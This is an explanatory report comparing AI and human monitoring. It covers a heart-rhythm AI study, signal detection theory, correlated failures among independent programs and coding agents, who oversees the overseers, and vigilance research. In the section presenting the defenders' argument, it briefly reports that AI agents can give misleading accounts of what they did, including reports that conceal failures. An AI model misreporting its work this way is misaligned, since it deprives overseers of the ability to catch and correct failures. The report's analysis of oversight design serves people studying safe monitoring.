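# AI Monitoring and Human Monitoring: Which Detects Failures Better, and Why Humans Might Still Watch from Outside

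## What monitoring involves and what the two sides claim

Monitoring means watching a process to notice when something is wrong. The monitor can be a person, such as an operator in a power station's control room, or a program. For decades, simple programs have compared readings with fixed limits and sounded an alarm when a reading crosses one. Real-time AI analytics learn patterns from data, analyse new data as it arrives, and raise an alarm or act on what they find. Their spread has started an argument about the role of human operators. Critics of human monitoring hold that the software detects faults better than people do and should make the decisions. Defenders reply that people still have to watch the whole system from outside and judge whether what it does is right.

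### Four tasks in a heart-monitoring service

A service that monitors patients for dangerous heart rhythms, for example, divides the work among software, a technician and a physician. A patient who has fainted or felt palpitations wears a small recorder for days or weeks. The recording goes to a testing facility, where software labels each heartbeat. A technician reviews the recording, corrects the labels and picks out episodes for a report. A physician reads the report and decides on treatment.

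*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025) compared 167 such technicians with the AI model DeepRhythmAI, on recordings from 14,606 American patients who wore the device for two weeks on average. Panels of cardiologists examined a sample of 5,235 events that the technicians or the model had picked out. The study used the panels' verdicts as the ground truth, the best available answer to whether a problem was present.

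The service involves four tasks, which people arguing over AI often confuse. Detection is noticing that something in two weeks of heartbeats is abnormal. Diagnosis is working out what it is, which might be a run of ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill, or just a loose electrode. The third task is deciding on treatment, which might mean a pacemaker, a drug or nothing. The fourth is oversight, and the person or body responsible for it chooses the software, sets how readily it raises an alarm, can switch it off, and answers for the results. The comparison tested detection and a good part of diagnosis. It did not test treatment decisions, and the only change it proposes is for the model to replace the technician, with a physician still confirming the episodes the model selects.

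People can watch a system closely and still lack the authority to change it. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Union's data protection supervisor, the EDPS. In this report, "human oversight" therefore means people watching an automated system with the knowledge and the authority to intervene in it.

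### Measuring detection

Four numbers describe how a monitor performs at detection:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of real problems that the monitor detects. The rest are misses.
- **False-alarm rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags.
- **Base rate** is how common real problems are among all the cases watched. It depends on the patients, or the machines or the transactions, and the monitor has no influence on it.
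- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alarms that are real problems, which is the number that matters most to whoever has to answer the alarms.

The table below turns the percentages from the heart study into counts for 10,000 checks. One check means searching one patient's whole recording for one of five dangerous rhythms. The percentages imply a base rate of about 4.5%, or 455 real cases.

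| | Rhythm present (455) | Rhythm absent (9,545) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hits: AI 449, technicians 365 | False alarms: AI 181, technicians 76 |
| **No alarm** | Misses: AI 6, technicians 90 | Correctly left alone: AI 9,364, technicians 9,469 |

The model had a sensitivity of 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians. The technicians had a lower false-alarm rate, 0.8% against the model's 1.9%, and 83% of their alarms were real, compared with 71% of the model's.

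The model is better than the technicians on one measure and worse on two others, so the choice between them depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. For dangerous heart rhythms, most people would accept more false alarms to miss fewer cases. The model missed 3.2 diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and the technicians missed 44.3. The choice seems harder for ventricular tachycardia lasting ten seconds or more. The model detected 98% of cases and the technicians 64%, but only 27% of the model's alarms were real, so a physician would receive nearly three false alarms for every true one. The share of alarms that are real, called positive predictive value, falls further when problems are rarer, even if the monitor is just as good.

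*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* has some limits that matter for the larger dispute. The technicians knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, and the model did not. The study also compared new software with technicians who used older software. Finally, the count of misses leaves out any rhythm that both the model and the technicians missed, so the true sensitivity of each could be lower by an unknown amount.

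### In the loop, on the loop and outside it

Writers on automation describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data, acts and takes in the results. A human in the loop takes part in each decision. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, give the example of software that screens candidates for a clinical trial while a researcher confirms its selections. A human on the loop lets the system run and steps in when something unusual happens. In their example, software processes routine reports of non-serious side effects and passes those it cannot handle to a person. Some writers add a human over the loop, who sets objectives without seeing individual cases. This arrangement scales well, but harm to individuals is discovered late, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out.

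The term "human in the loop" is used loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to three separate traditions. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, the person authorises the consequential act. In machine learning, the person supplies feedback for training. *Humanwashing* (2026) quotes a typical definition, which requires only human input "at some level", and calls it practically meaningless.

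Being in the loop may make a person less suitable as an overseer. Salgado-Criado (2025), in *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, uses control theory to argue that someone who takes part in every decision is a component of the control system, whereas an overseer is "an external observer of the entire control loop" with authority to step in when the whole loop, including its people, departs from its intended behaviour. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, similarly distinguish a task layer from an oversight layer. For example, a radiologist who reads scans flagged by an AI tool belongs to the task layer, while the senior radiologist who audits those readings belongs to the oversight layer.

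An external monitor is one that does not depend on the data, design or incentives of the system it watches, so it can notice when that system, including its built-in monitors, has failed.

An operator who reads only the system's own dashboard, however alert, is not an external monitor, because a sensor frozen at a normal value produces a normal dashboard. A physician in an AI-only heart service would be in much the same position. The physician could reject a false alarm but could not find an event the AI missed, because no health professional would ever see large parts of the recording. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only "if the human can independently see into the loop".

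An auditor with separate data does much better. The auditor can find failures that never appeared on any dashboard by reading a random sample of recordings afresh, or by checking the service's reports against later hospital admissions. But Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from an AI system's output should approve it, and an auditor whose income depends on a clean report does not meet that standard. The auditor is also slow, and may find a fault weeks after it caused harm.

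A second AI model from the same developer is at best a partly external monitor. It runs separately and may have its own data feed, but if the same people built both models, from similar training data and with the same commercial interest in good results, both may miss the same problems. How external it is depends on its error correlation with the first model, meaning the degree to which the two fail on the same cases.

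The definition does not mention humans. Software from an unrelated developer, with its own sensors, could meet it, but an employee at a dashboard does not. Salgado-Criado therefore separates the need for oversight from the question of who should carry it out.

### The critics' argument

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, argues with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) that AI working alone is likely to outperform both physicians and physician-AI teams at the cognitive parts of medicine. They write that putting people in or on the loop to correct the AI's errors is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They rely partly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that adding a person lowered performance when the AI alone outperformed the person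 alone.

In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026), Emre Kazim, co-founder of the company Holistic AI, notes that a single fraud-detection model may evaluate millions of transactions an hour. At that pace, he argues, human reviewers can at best explain failures afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also states that keeping a human in the loop is often impractical, partly because some decisions happen too quickly.

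Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. AI analytics detect more of the real problems than people do, faster and at lower cost. *(Empirical.)*
2. Once the AI is the better detector, a person who checks its work makes the result worse or slower. *(Empirical.)*
3. The better detector should decide what to do. *(Mostly a value premise.)*
4. So decisions should move from people to machines. *(Conclusion.)*

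The argument depends mostly on the step from detecting failures to making decisions. That step makes the factual assumption that whoever detects well will also choose well. It also assumes that accuracy gives a person or an AI the right to decide, which no score on a detection test can establish.

Most of the critics accept the conclusion only within limits. Emanuel and his co-authors confine it to cognitive medical tasks and concede that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases. Kazim wants one AI system to watch another, but insists that the watching system be independent and that people define the rules and thresholds and be responsible for the outcomes. Commercial interests are also involved. Kazim's company sells AI governance. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start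 dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

### The reply

The defenders' case combines a point about failure with a point about values:

1. A fault in a system can also corrupt the data and alarms that would reveal the fault, so the system's own reports cannot establish that it is working. *(Empirical, as to how often this happens.)*
2. An external monitor can catch some of these failures, and people can do that job. *(Empirical.)*
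3. Some judgements should stay with people even where machines are more accurate: what counts as harm, which risks to accept, who answers for the outcome. *(Values.)*
4. So people should go on watching from outside, with the authority to intervene. *(Conclusion.)*

Much of the argument about failure comes from Mitchell and colleagues, who note that AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, can give misleading accounts of what they did, including reports that conceal failures. They reject the view that better-trained AI will make human oversight obsolete, but their main thesis is that overseeing AI wears down the skills people need to do it.

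Johann Laux, who studies the law of oversight, gave an example involving values on the Oxford Internet Institute's podcast in 2026. Suppose ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the developer of the screening software has defined a result as unfair if one group's selection rate falls below 80% of the other's. The software proposes four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the software should flag the result, yet a reasonable manager might consider it fair. The software can compute the ratio, but people have to decide whether 80% was the right threshold and whether it should apply to a group this small.

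Physicians make the same kind of argument about treatment. Parsons and Rodman grant that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but they hold that weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome remain a clinician's job however accurate the AI becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). His association represents the people whose role is in question. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), a published exchange with Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the physician Wachter concedes that AI will eventually turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem. He disagrees with them about how much of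 medicine lies beyond diagnosis and the choice of treatment.

Others would divide the work between AI and humans. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, in an editorial that the Radiological Society of North America publicised (RSNA (2025)), want AI systems and radiologists to have clearly separate roles. They argue that blending the roles has so far left medicine "stuck between distrust and dependence".

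The two arguments in the reply are independent, and neither is enough to show that a person should watch the system. Independent software might meet the need for an external monitor. The argument from values would hold even if a machine detected every fault, but people could satisfy it by setting the thresholds and answering for the results, without ever looking at a live feed. The case for having people watch depends on whether they catch failures from outside that independent software would miss, which can be tested.

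## What detection theory says about one monitor and two

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how a monitor separates real problems from harmless variation. Engineers developed it to rate receivers that picked radio signals out of noise, and psychologists extended it to people in the 1950s. It describes receivers and people in the same units, which Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock list as one of its advantages in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory* (2000). The theory can settle some parts of the dispute over human monitoring by arithmetic, without an experiment.

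### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a monitor reduces everything it observes about a case to one number, the strength of the evidence that something is wrong. For a pump, the number might be how hard it vibrates. Healthy pumps vibrate by varying amounts, so their readings form a bell curve. Failing pumps vibrate harder on average, so their readings form a second bell curve to the right of the first. The curves overlap because a few healthy pumps vibrate harder than some failing ones, and nobody who has only this number can tell those apart.

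The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is the monitor's discriminability, or d′ ("d-prime"). At a d′ of 0, the monitor does no better than chance. At 1 the curves overlap heavily, and at 4 they barely overlap.

The monitor also needs a threshold, a reading above which it raises an alarm. The monitor's sensitivity is the share of failing pumps that read above the threshold, and its false-alarm rate is the share of healthy pumps that do. Lowering the threshold catches more failing pumps but also flags more healthy ones. To improve one rate without worsening the other, the monitor needs a larger d′, which requires better data or better analysis.

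Anyone who knows the two rates can work back to d′:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(98%) is about 2.05.

In the heart-rhythm comparison, the formula gives a d′ of about 4.3 for the AI model and 3.3 for the technicians, so a difference in thresholds alone doesn't explain why the model detected more of the dangerous rhythms and raised more false alarms. If the developer raised the model's threshold until its false-alarm rate fell to the technicians' 0.8%, it would still detect about 97% of the dangerous rhythms, compared with their 80%. This estimate assumes bell curves of equal width, which real recordings may not follow.

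The theory also assumes that each case either is or is not a problem. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that real problems are often a matter of degree. The rule they use for American air traffic defines a conflict as two aircraft within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. But a controller may act on two climbing or descending planes 8 miles apart and leave alone two in level flight 6 miles apart. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply the theory to people who oversee AI and include unfair outputs among the things to detect. People disagree about unfairness more than about distances between aircraft, so a d′ score for detecting it partly measures agreement with whoever decided which outputs count as unfair.

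### Where the threshold goes

The best threshold depends on how common problems are and on how bad each kind of mistake is. An alarm is worth raising when the odds that a problem is present, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceed the cost of a false alarm. Those odds are the odds before anyone looked, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is with a problem than without one. Rearranging gives the rule: raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio is greater than

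β* = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

where p is the base rate. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give a general version in which each cost is the difference between a wrong answer and a right one.

Engineers can estimate p from records, but someone has to judge the second factor, which is how many false alarms one missed heart rhythm is worth.

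The table shows how much a single monitor's results depend on how serious a miss is considered to be. The monitor has a d′ of 3.7 and checks 100,000 cases, of which 100 are bad. Each row uses the best threshold for a different view of how serious a miss is.

| If one miss is as bad as | Problems detected (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 73 | 99 | 42% |
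| 100 false alarms | 89 | 670 | 12% |
| 2,100 false alarms | 98 | 4,995 | 2% |

The bottom row is a monitor with 98% sensitivity and a 5% false-alarm rate, which a buyer might find impressive. Whoever chose that setting treated a miss as about 2,100 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without realizing it. A customer who keeps a vendor's default threshold also accepts such a ratio. The right ratio can't be derived from the statistics, so someone has to choose it, and who that should be is a separate question.

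### Rare problems

The 2% in the bottom row is so low because the problems are rare. The monitor catches 98 of the 100 bad cases, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 harmless ones, or 4,995. Only 98 of its 5,093 alarms are real, a positive predictive value of 1.9%, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the monitor's 98% sensitivity even though nearly all its alarms are false.

If 4.5% of the cases were bad, as in the heart study, nearly half of the same monitor's alarms would be real. To match that proportion when only one case in 1,000 is bad, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%, a fiftieth of its actual rate.

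Such ratios occur in practice. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of possible conflicts, well over half of the alarms may be false, according to Wickens and Colcombe in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). Designers usually set thresholds low because they assume that misses are worse than false alarms. The people who answer the alarms may then respond late or stop responding, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When that happens, the system's high sensitivity does not protect the patient or the aircraft.

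The absence of an alarm, on the other hand, is informative. The monitor passes 94,907 cases, and two of them are bad. A person who reread all the passed cases to find those two would read about 47,000 for each one.

### An alarm followed by a person

Control rooms, cockpits and automated factories commonly use an alarm and a person in sequence. When the alarm sounds, the person checks the data, confirms or rejects the warning, and acts. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled this arrangement as two detectors, each receiving noisy information that partly overlaps with the other's.

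Sorkin and Woods found that designers usually set an alarm's threshold to give the best hit and false-alarm rates for the alarm by itself. They found that this setting is not the best one for the alarm and the person together, because the person has limited time and uses the alarm differently depending on how often it sounds. According to Wickens and Colcombe's summary, the analysis implies that the pair can outperform the person alone only when the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low. Sorkin and Woods expected large gains from tuning the alarm to the person's workload.

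A pair can also do worse than its better member, for example when the person looks only after the alarm sounds. If the alarm detects 98% of problems and the person recognises 80% of those, the pair detects 78%, fewer than either would alone. But the person also throws out most of the false alarms, so a larger share of the alarms that people act on are real. With the technicians' 0.8% false-alarm rate, about 40 of the 4,995 false alarms would remain if the person's mistakes are unrelated to the alarm's.

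Someone who watches the data throughout can do better, but has to weigh the alarm correctly. In the example, an alarm raises the chance of a problem from 0.1% to 1.9%, and silence lowers it to about one in 47,000. The person should therefore use two thresholds, requiring less evidence after an alarm and much more after silence.

Meyer and Kuchar calculated the most that such a pair can achieve when the person does this perfectly and has separate information. A person and an alarm that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the alarm's d′ is 2 and the person's is still 1, they can reach at most 2.06, barely more than the alarm alone. Part of the loss comes from the alarm giving only a yes or a no. If it gave the full strength of its evidence, the pair could reach 2.24, the square root of the sum of their squared d′ values.

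People fall short of these ceilings. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people tended to give good alarms too little weight and worthless ones too much. When one member of the pair is much better than the other, small errors in how much each is trusted can hurt detection more than the weaker one helps it. This is a sound theoretical basis for the critics' second premise, that a person who checks a better detector makes the result worse. It applies where the person and the machine judge the same question, differ widely in ability and produce a single verdict. Meyer and Kuchar also caution that an alarm may help in ways their analysis omits, for instance by saving effort or keeping an operator aware of the situation.

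### When both monitors miss

A second monitor adds most when it catches what the first one missed, so we need to calculate the chance that both miss the same problem. Each monitor gets a score of 1 for a real problem it misses and 0 for one it detects. The averages of these scores are the miss rates, m1 and m2. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both monitors miss, so its average is the chance of a joint miss.

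If the misses are independent, that average is m1·m2. If they are correlated, the definition of correlation adds a term, r multiplied by the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of a score that is always 0 or 1 is √(m(1−m)), so:

P(both miss) = m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1−m1)·m2(1−m2))

Suppose an AI monitor misses 2% of problems and a person misses 20%, so the standard deviations of their errors are 0.14 and 0.4. If the errors are independent, both miss 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 of the problems, or 0.4%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.15, which many researchers would call weak, the joint miss rate rises by 0.15 × 0.14 × 0.4 = 0.0084 to 0.0124, about three times the rate with independent errors.

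A correlation of 0.15 is stronger than it looks, because two monitors with such different miss rates cannot have a correlation above about 0.29. If their errors are independent, the person catches 80% of the failures the AI misses. That share falls to 38% at a correlation of 0.15 and to zero at about 0.29.

These gains also depend on what happens after the alarm. The next table counts misses among 10,000 real problems.

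| Arrangement | Misses if errors are independent | Misses at a correlation of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 200 | 200 |
| Person alone | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Act if either raises an alarm | 40 | 124 |
| Act only if both do | 2,160 | 2,076 |

Even a person who is ten times as likely as the AI to miss a problem catches between a third and four-fifths of the problems the AI misses, provided that somebody acts on either alarm. If nobody acts until both the AI and the person raise an alarm, the two together miss more problems than the person would alone. The proposed heart service works under the rule in the bottom row, because its physician sees only the episodes that the AI model selects.

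Acting whenever either monitor raises an alarm produces more false alarms. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, 100 of them bad, a person who read every case with the technicians' false-alarm rate would add about 760 false alarms. That person would also find, on average, 1.6 of the two problems the AI missed if the person's errors and the AI's were independent, or 0.76 if the errors had a correlation of 0.15. For an organisation that treats a miss as 2,100 times as bad as a false alarm, even the smaller gain justifies the extra false alarms, but it may not justify the labour of reading 100,000 cases.

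Lowering the AI's threshold would achieve some of the same gain without the person. If the AI alone raised as many false alarms as the pair, it would detect about 98.3% of problems. The pair would detect 99.6% if their errors were independent and 98.8% if the errors had a correlation of 0.15. The correlation therefore determines whether the person is a substantial safeguard or adds little more than a lower threshold would, at greater expense.

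The heart study cannot be used to calculate this correlation because it did not count the cases that both monitors missed. Measuring the correlation requires a ground truth that comes from neither monitor.

### Shared information and shared mistakes

Two monitors may miss the same things because they use the same information. Elvers and Elrif (1997), in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, tested this with people who watched a system for abnormal states alongside an automated alarm. The person and the alarm used the same information in some conditions, partly overlapping information in others, and separate information in the rest. The experimenters also varied both monitors' thresholds and gave participants an easy or difficult tracking task to do at the same time.

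The pair's discriminability fell as the two sets of information became more dependent. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, especially when the information overlapped, and Elvers and Elrif thought that overlap was probably closer to real life. Their experiment supports the defenders' argument for watching from outside, but it also counts against the usual practice of seating human monitors in front of the system's own displays.

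Programs written by different people can also make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams independently write a program for the same task and a vote among the programs decides the output. The result should be highly reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption on a detection task in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program that uses radar reflections to decide whether an object is a threat that an interceptor should meet. They told the students not to discuss the work and admitted only programs that passed 200 random tests.

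Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 resulting programs on a million further cases. Six never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed all appeared at both universities, so common teachers did not explain them.

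Four programmers made the mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact mathematics, but comparing cosines goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones.

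The programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson said their result might not extend to other programs and did not show that the method never works. The method's proponents objected anyway, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what the experiment had done.

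Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers and got a similar result. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, they gave the original specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software. The 48 programs that passed the entry test came from five agent systems and used three programming languages. They failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected. There were 146 pairs written in different languages where both programs had failures, and in 81 of them the two programs failed on exactly the same cases. Many programs made the same geometrical error about the smallest circle that encloses three points.

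Redundancy still helped. When Ron and colleagues let every possible trio of programs vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst trio failed 419 times. Voting largely removed the faults found in only one program but left those that several shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Failures were more strongly correlated on unusual inputs, such as values at the limit of what a problem allows. Voting by three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and less than 30% when the same model wrote all three. A single average value of r may therefore understate the correlation between monitors in unusual cases, where a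 second opinion matters most.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in systems that must almost never fail. Independence is hard to test even in the less demanding example above. Among 1,000 real problems, two independent monitors would both miss about 4, while two monitors with a correlation of 0.15 would both miss about 12. At a base rate of one in 1,000, collecting those problems takes a million cases.

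### Who monitors the monitor

A monitor that can fail seems to need a monitor of its own, and so on without end. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives, and economists have since asked the same question about firms and governments.

In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz discuss the firm using the example of people loading a truck together. Nobody can easily tell who lifted how much, so each person has a reason to slack off. The team can appoint someone to watch, but the watcher can slack off too. Their solution is to let the watcher keep whatever remains after everyone else has been paid. The watcher then loses money by slacking off, so the team doesn't need a second watcher.

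This works when the watcher loses something from failures. If an AI model's misses harm patients while its owner collects the fees, the person with a claim on the profits may prefer not to find them. Mitchell and colleagues' rule against approval by anyone who benefits conflicts with Alchian and Demsetz's solution, and the choice between them depends on who bears the loss from a miss.

In his Nobel lecture, Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, denied that the regress has to be infinite and described several ways out:

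- A physical device can enforce a rule without a guard, like the spikes that slash the tyres of cars leaving a car park by the wrong exit.
- Some people, whom Hurwicz called "intervenors", are honest by conviction and have the power to correct guardians below them.
- Voters can remove officials who fail to supervise their subordinates.
- Ambition can do the work of honesty. In one of his examples, officials ran a sting operation against corrupt colleagues and advanced their own careers by it.
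- Three guards can form a circle in which each watches another, as long as the watching succeeds in keeping them truthful.

Most of these remedies deal with dishonesty or laziness. But a frozen sensor misleads honest monitors too, and three guards who check each other in a circle will find no fault with one another if they all rely on it.

For honest mistakes, the joint-miss calculation gives a different way to decide when to stop adding monitors. Three independent monitors that each miss 20% of problems will all miss the same problem only 0.8% of the time, so a few layers can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. But if 1% of problems leave no trace in the data that all the monitors share, adding more layers that use the same data can't bring the miss rate below 1%. An external monitor with its own data can, even if it isn't very good.

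### Whether the second monitor has to be human

The formulas are the same whether the second monitor is a person or a program. Its value depends on its miss rate, how strongly its errors correlate with the first monitor's, and whether anyone acts on its alarm. A person's errors might correlate only weakly with an AI monitor's, because people learn differently and can telephone the ward or walk over to the pump. A person who reads the same screen as the AI loses much of that advantage. A program with its own sensors could have the same advantage.

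The regress gives a better reason to involve people. Hurwicz's voters and ambitious officials, and Alchian and Demsetz's profit-taker, all stand to gain or lose by how well the monitoring works, while software has no career to protect and no vote. These people need reliable reports of failures and the power to replace the monitor, whether human or software, but they don't need to watch a live feed.

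Suppose a second program, which misses 2% of problems like the first, replaces the person watching the live feed. If the person's errors have a correlation of 0.15 with the first program's, the formula shows that fewer problems will get past both monitors after the switch as long as the correlation between the two programs' errors is below about 0.61. If the person's errors are fully independent, that correlation has to be below about 0.18. The coding experiments suggest that programs can easily exceed both figures, although correlations between AI systems that actually work as monitors would be better evidence. The person's 20% miss rate also assumes someone who is still paying attention after hours in which almost nothing has gone wrong.

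## Laboratory experiments on people as monitors

In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. His experiments began the laboratory study of how well people keep watch.

### The clock test

Mackworth examined the operators' working conditions and imitated them in a laboratory, as Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. For two hours, people watched a plain white dial on which a single hand moved in small, equal steps. They had to report when the hand occasionally made a double jump. Detection fell by 10 to 15% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Mackworth published the result in *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948).

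Most later experiments that tracked performance over time found that it dropped in a similar way, steeply at first and then more slowly. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, a decline in a person's detection of rare signals as a watch goes on. They long assumed that keeping watch was dull but easy, and that people missed signals because they had too little to do. Grier et al. (2003) point to studies that contradict this, in which people rated the mental workload of such tasks as high.

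### Why detections fall

An observer who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling them from noise (a lower d′) or more reluctant to report doubtful ones (a higher threshold). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of research on which of these happens.

The first two teams to apply detection theory disagreed. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the threshold rose and d′ held steady, although detections had not declined in their experiment. That same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor used a clock whose hand occasionally paused, and found that d′ fell. In 1970 Swets, who had helped develop the theory, and Kristofferson reviewed more than ten studies in which d′ did not fall and five in which it did. All five used the pausing clock and came from Mackworth or Taylor. In *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (1995), See, Howe,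 Warm and Dember pooled the later evidence and found that d′ falls in some tasks, by an amount that depends on what people must compare and how quickly events arrive.

Recent work tends to attribute the vigilance decrement to a shift in threshold more than to a loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues describe one study that linked the decrement to a higher threshold, lower sensitivity (d′) and more lapses of attention. They also describe two later studies that used the same method and confirmed only the higher threshold and the lapses. In a conference abstract titled *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) also reported a shift in threshold.

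Lapses are hard to separate from the other two explanations. Someone who looks away, daydreams or dozes reports no signals and raises no false alarms. Klein and Feltmate point out that this looks much like a higher threshold combined with a lower d′ in the data.

The cause matters when a person serves as a second monitor, because an organisation can move a threshold by changing what it rewards, but a person who isn't looking can't catch anything. Suppose that, a fifth of the time, the person backing up the AI monitor in the earlier example isn't looking, whatever is on the screen. The share of the AI's misses that the person catches then falls from 80% to 64% if the person's and the AI's errors are otherwise independent, and from 38% to about 30% in the correlated case.

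### Automation complacency

Mackworth's observers worked without automation. An operator who watches an automated system has a further reason to look away, because the system is usually right. Checking the system less for this reason is called automation complacency.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested how well people catch malfunctions that an automated monitor misses. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, they steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. Participants were supposed to catch any the routine missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants in the constant group were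 missing many more of the routine's failures than those in the other group.

When participants had only the automation to watch, however, they detected its failures well whether or not its reliability changed. Complacency in this experiment therefore seems to have depended on having other tasks, which is realistic because people who monitor automation at work usually have other tasks too.

The complacent participants may also have been behaving reasonably. If a system is nearly always right and two other tasks need attention, checking it less often may be the best use of a person's time. The experiment counted missed failures but did not measure how much checking would have been worthwhile, given the attention it would have taken from the other tasks.

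### What brain recordings add

If people miss failures because their attention has drifted, recording their brain activity might give some warning. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2017) explores this possibility by reviewing experiments, most of which used electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp.

When people press the wrong button, a negative voltage appears over the front and centre of the scalp, peaking about 80 milliseconds after the press. A positive wave follows at around 350 milliseconds and seems to accompany awareness of the mistake. Similar waves appear when people watch someone else make a mistake, with the negative one arriving about 230 to 250 milliseconds after the error. In most of the studies the review covers, at least one of these waves also appeared when a machine made the error, whether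 it was a computer, a virtual character or a device that people controlled with their brain signals.

Somon and colleagues were cautious about applying this to a control room. Most of the machines in these experiments made movements that an observer could anticipate, as one can with a person reaching for a cup, but an automated plant makes no such movements. When people share control with a machine, they also feel less responsible for the outcome, and some of the signals are weaker. Researchers usually average the signal over many errors, which is difficult with a reliable machine because it makes few.

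The same group then tried a more realistic task. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022) asked 20 people to supervise a simulated aircraft that steered itself around obstacles, and analysed the 18 with usable recordings. Each time an obstacle appeared, the simulator indicated whether it would turn left or right. The display then froze until the participant had judged the choice correct or wrong. Each person judged 300 choices, 40% of them wrong, over two sessions of about 75 minutes.

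The participants judged 97.6% of the simulator's choices correctly and were as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but they reported becoming much sleepier and more bored. Early in the experiment, theta activity, a brain rhythm of 4 to 8 cycles per second that researchers associate with checking for errors, was stronger after the simulator's mistakes than after its correct choices. By the end, the theta response to mistakes had weakened. Activity at 8 to 10 cycles per second, which tends to rise as people become less alert, had increased after correct choices.

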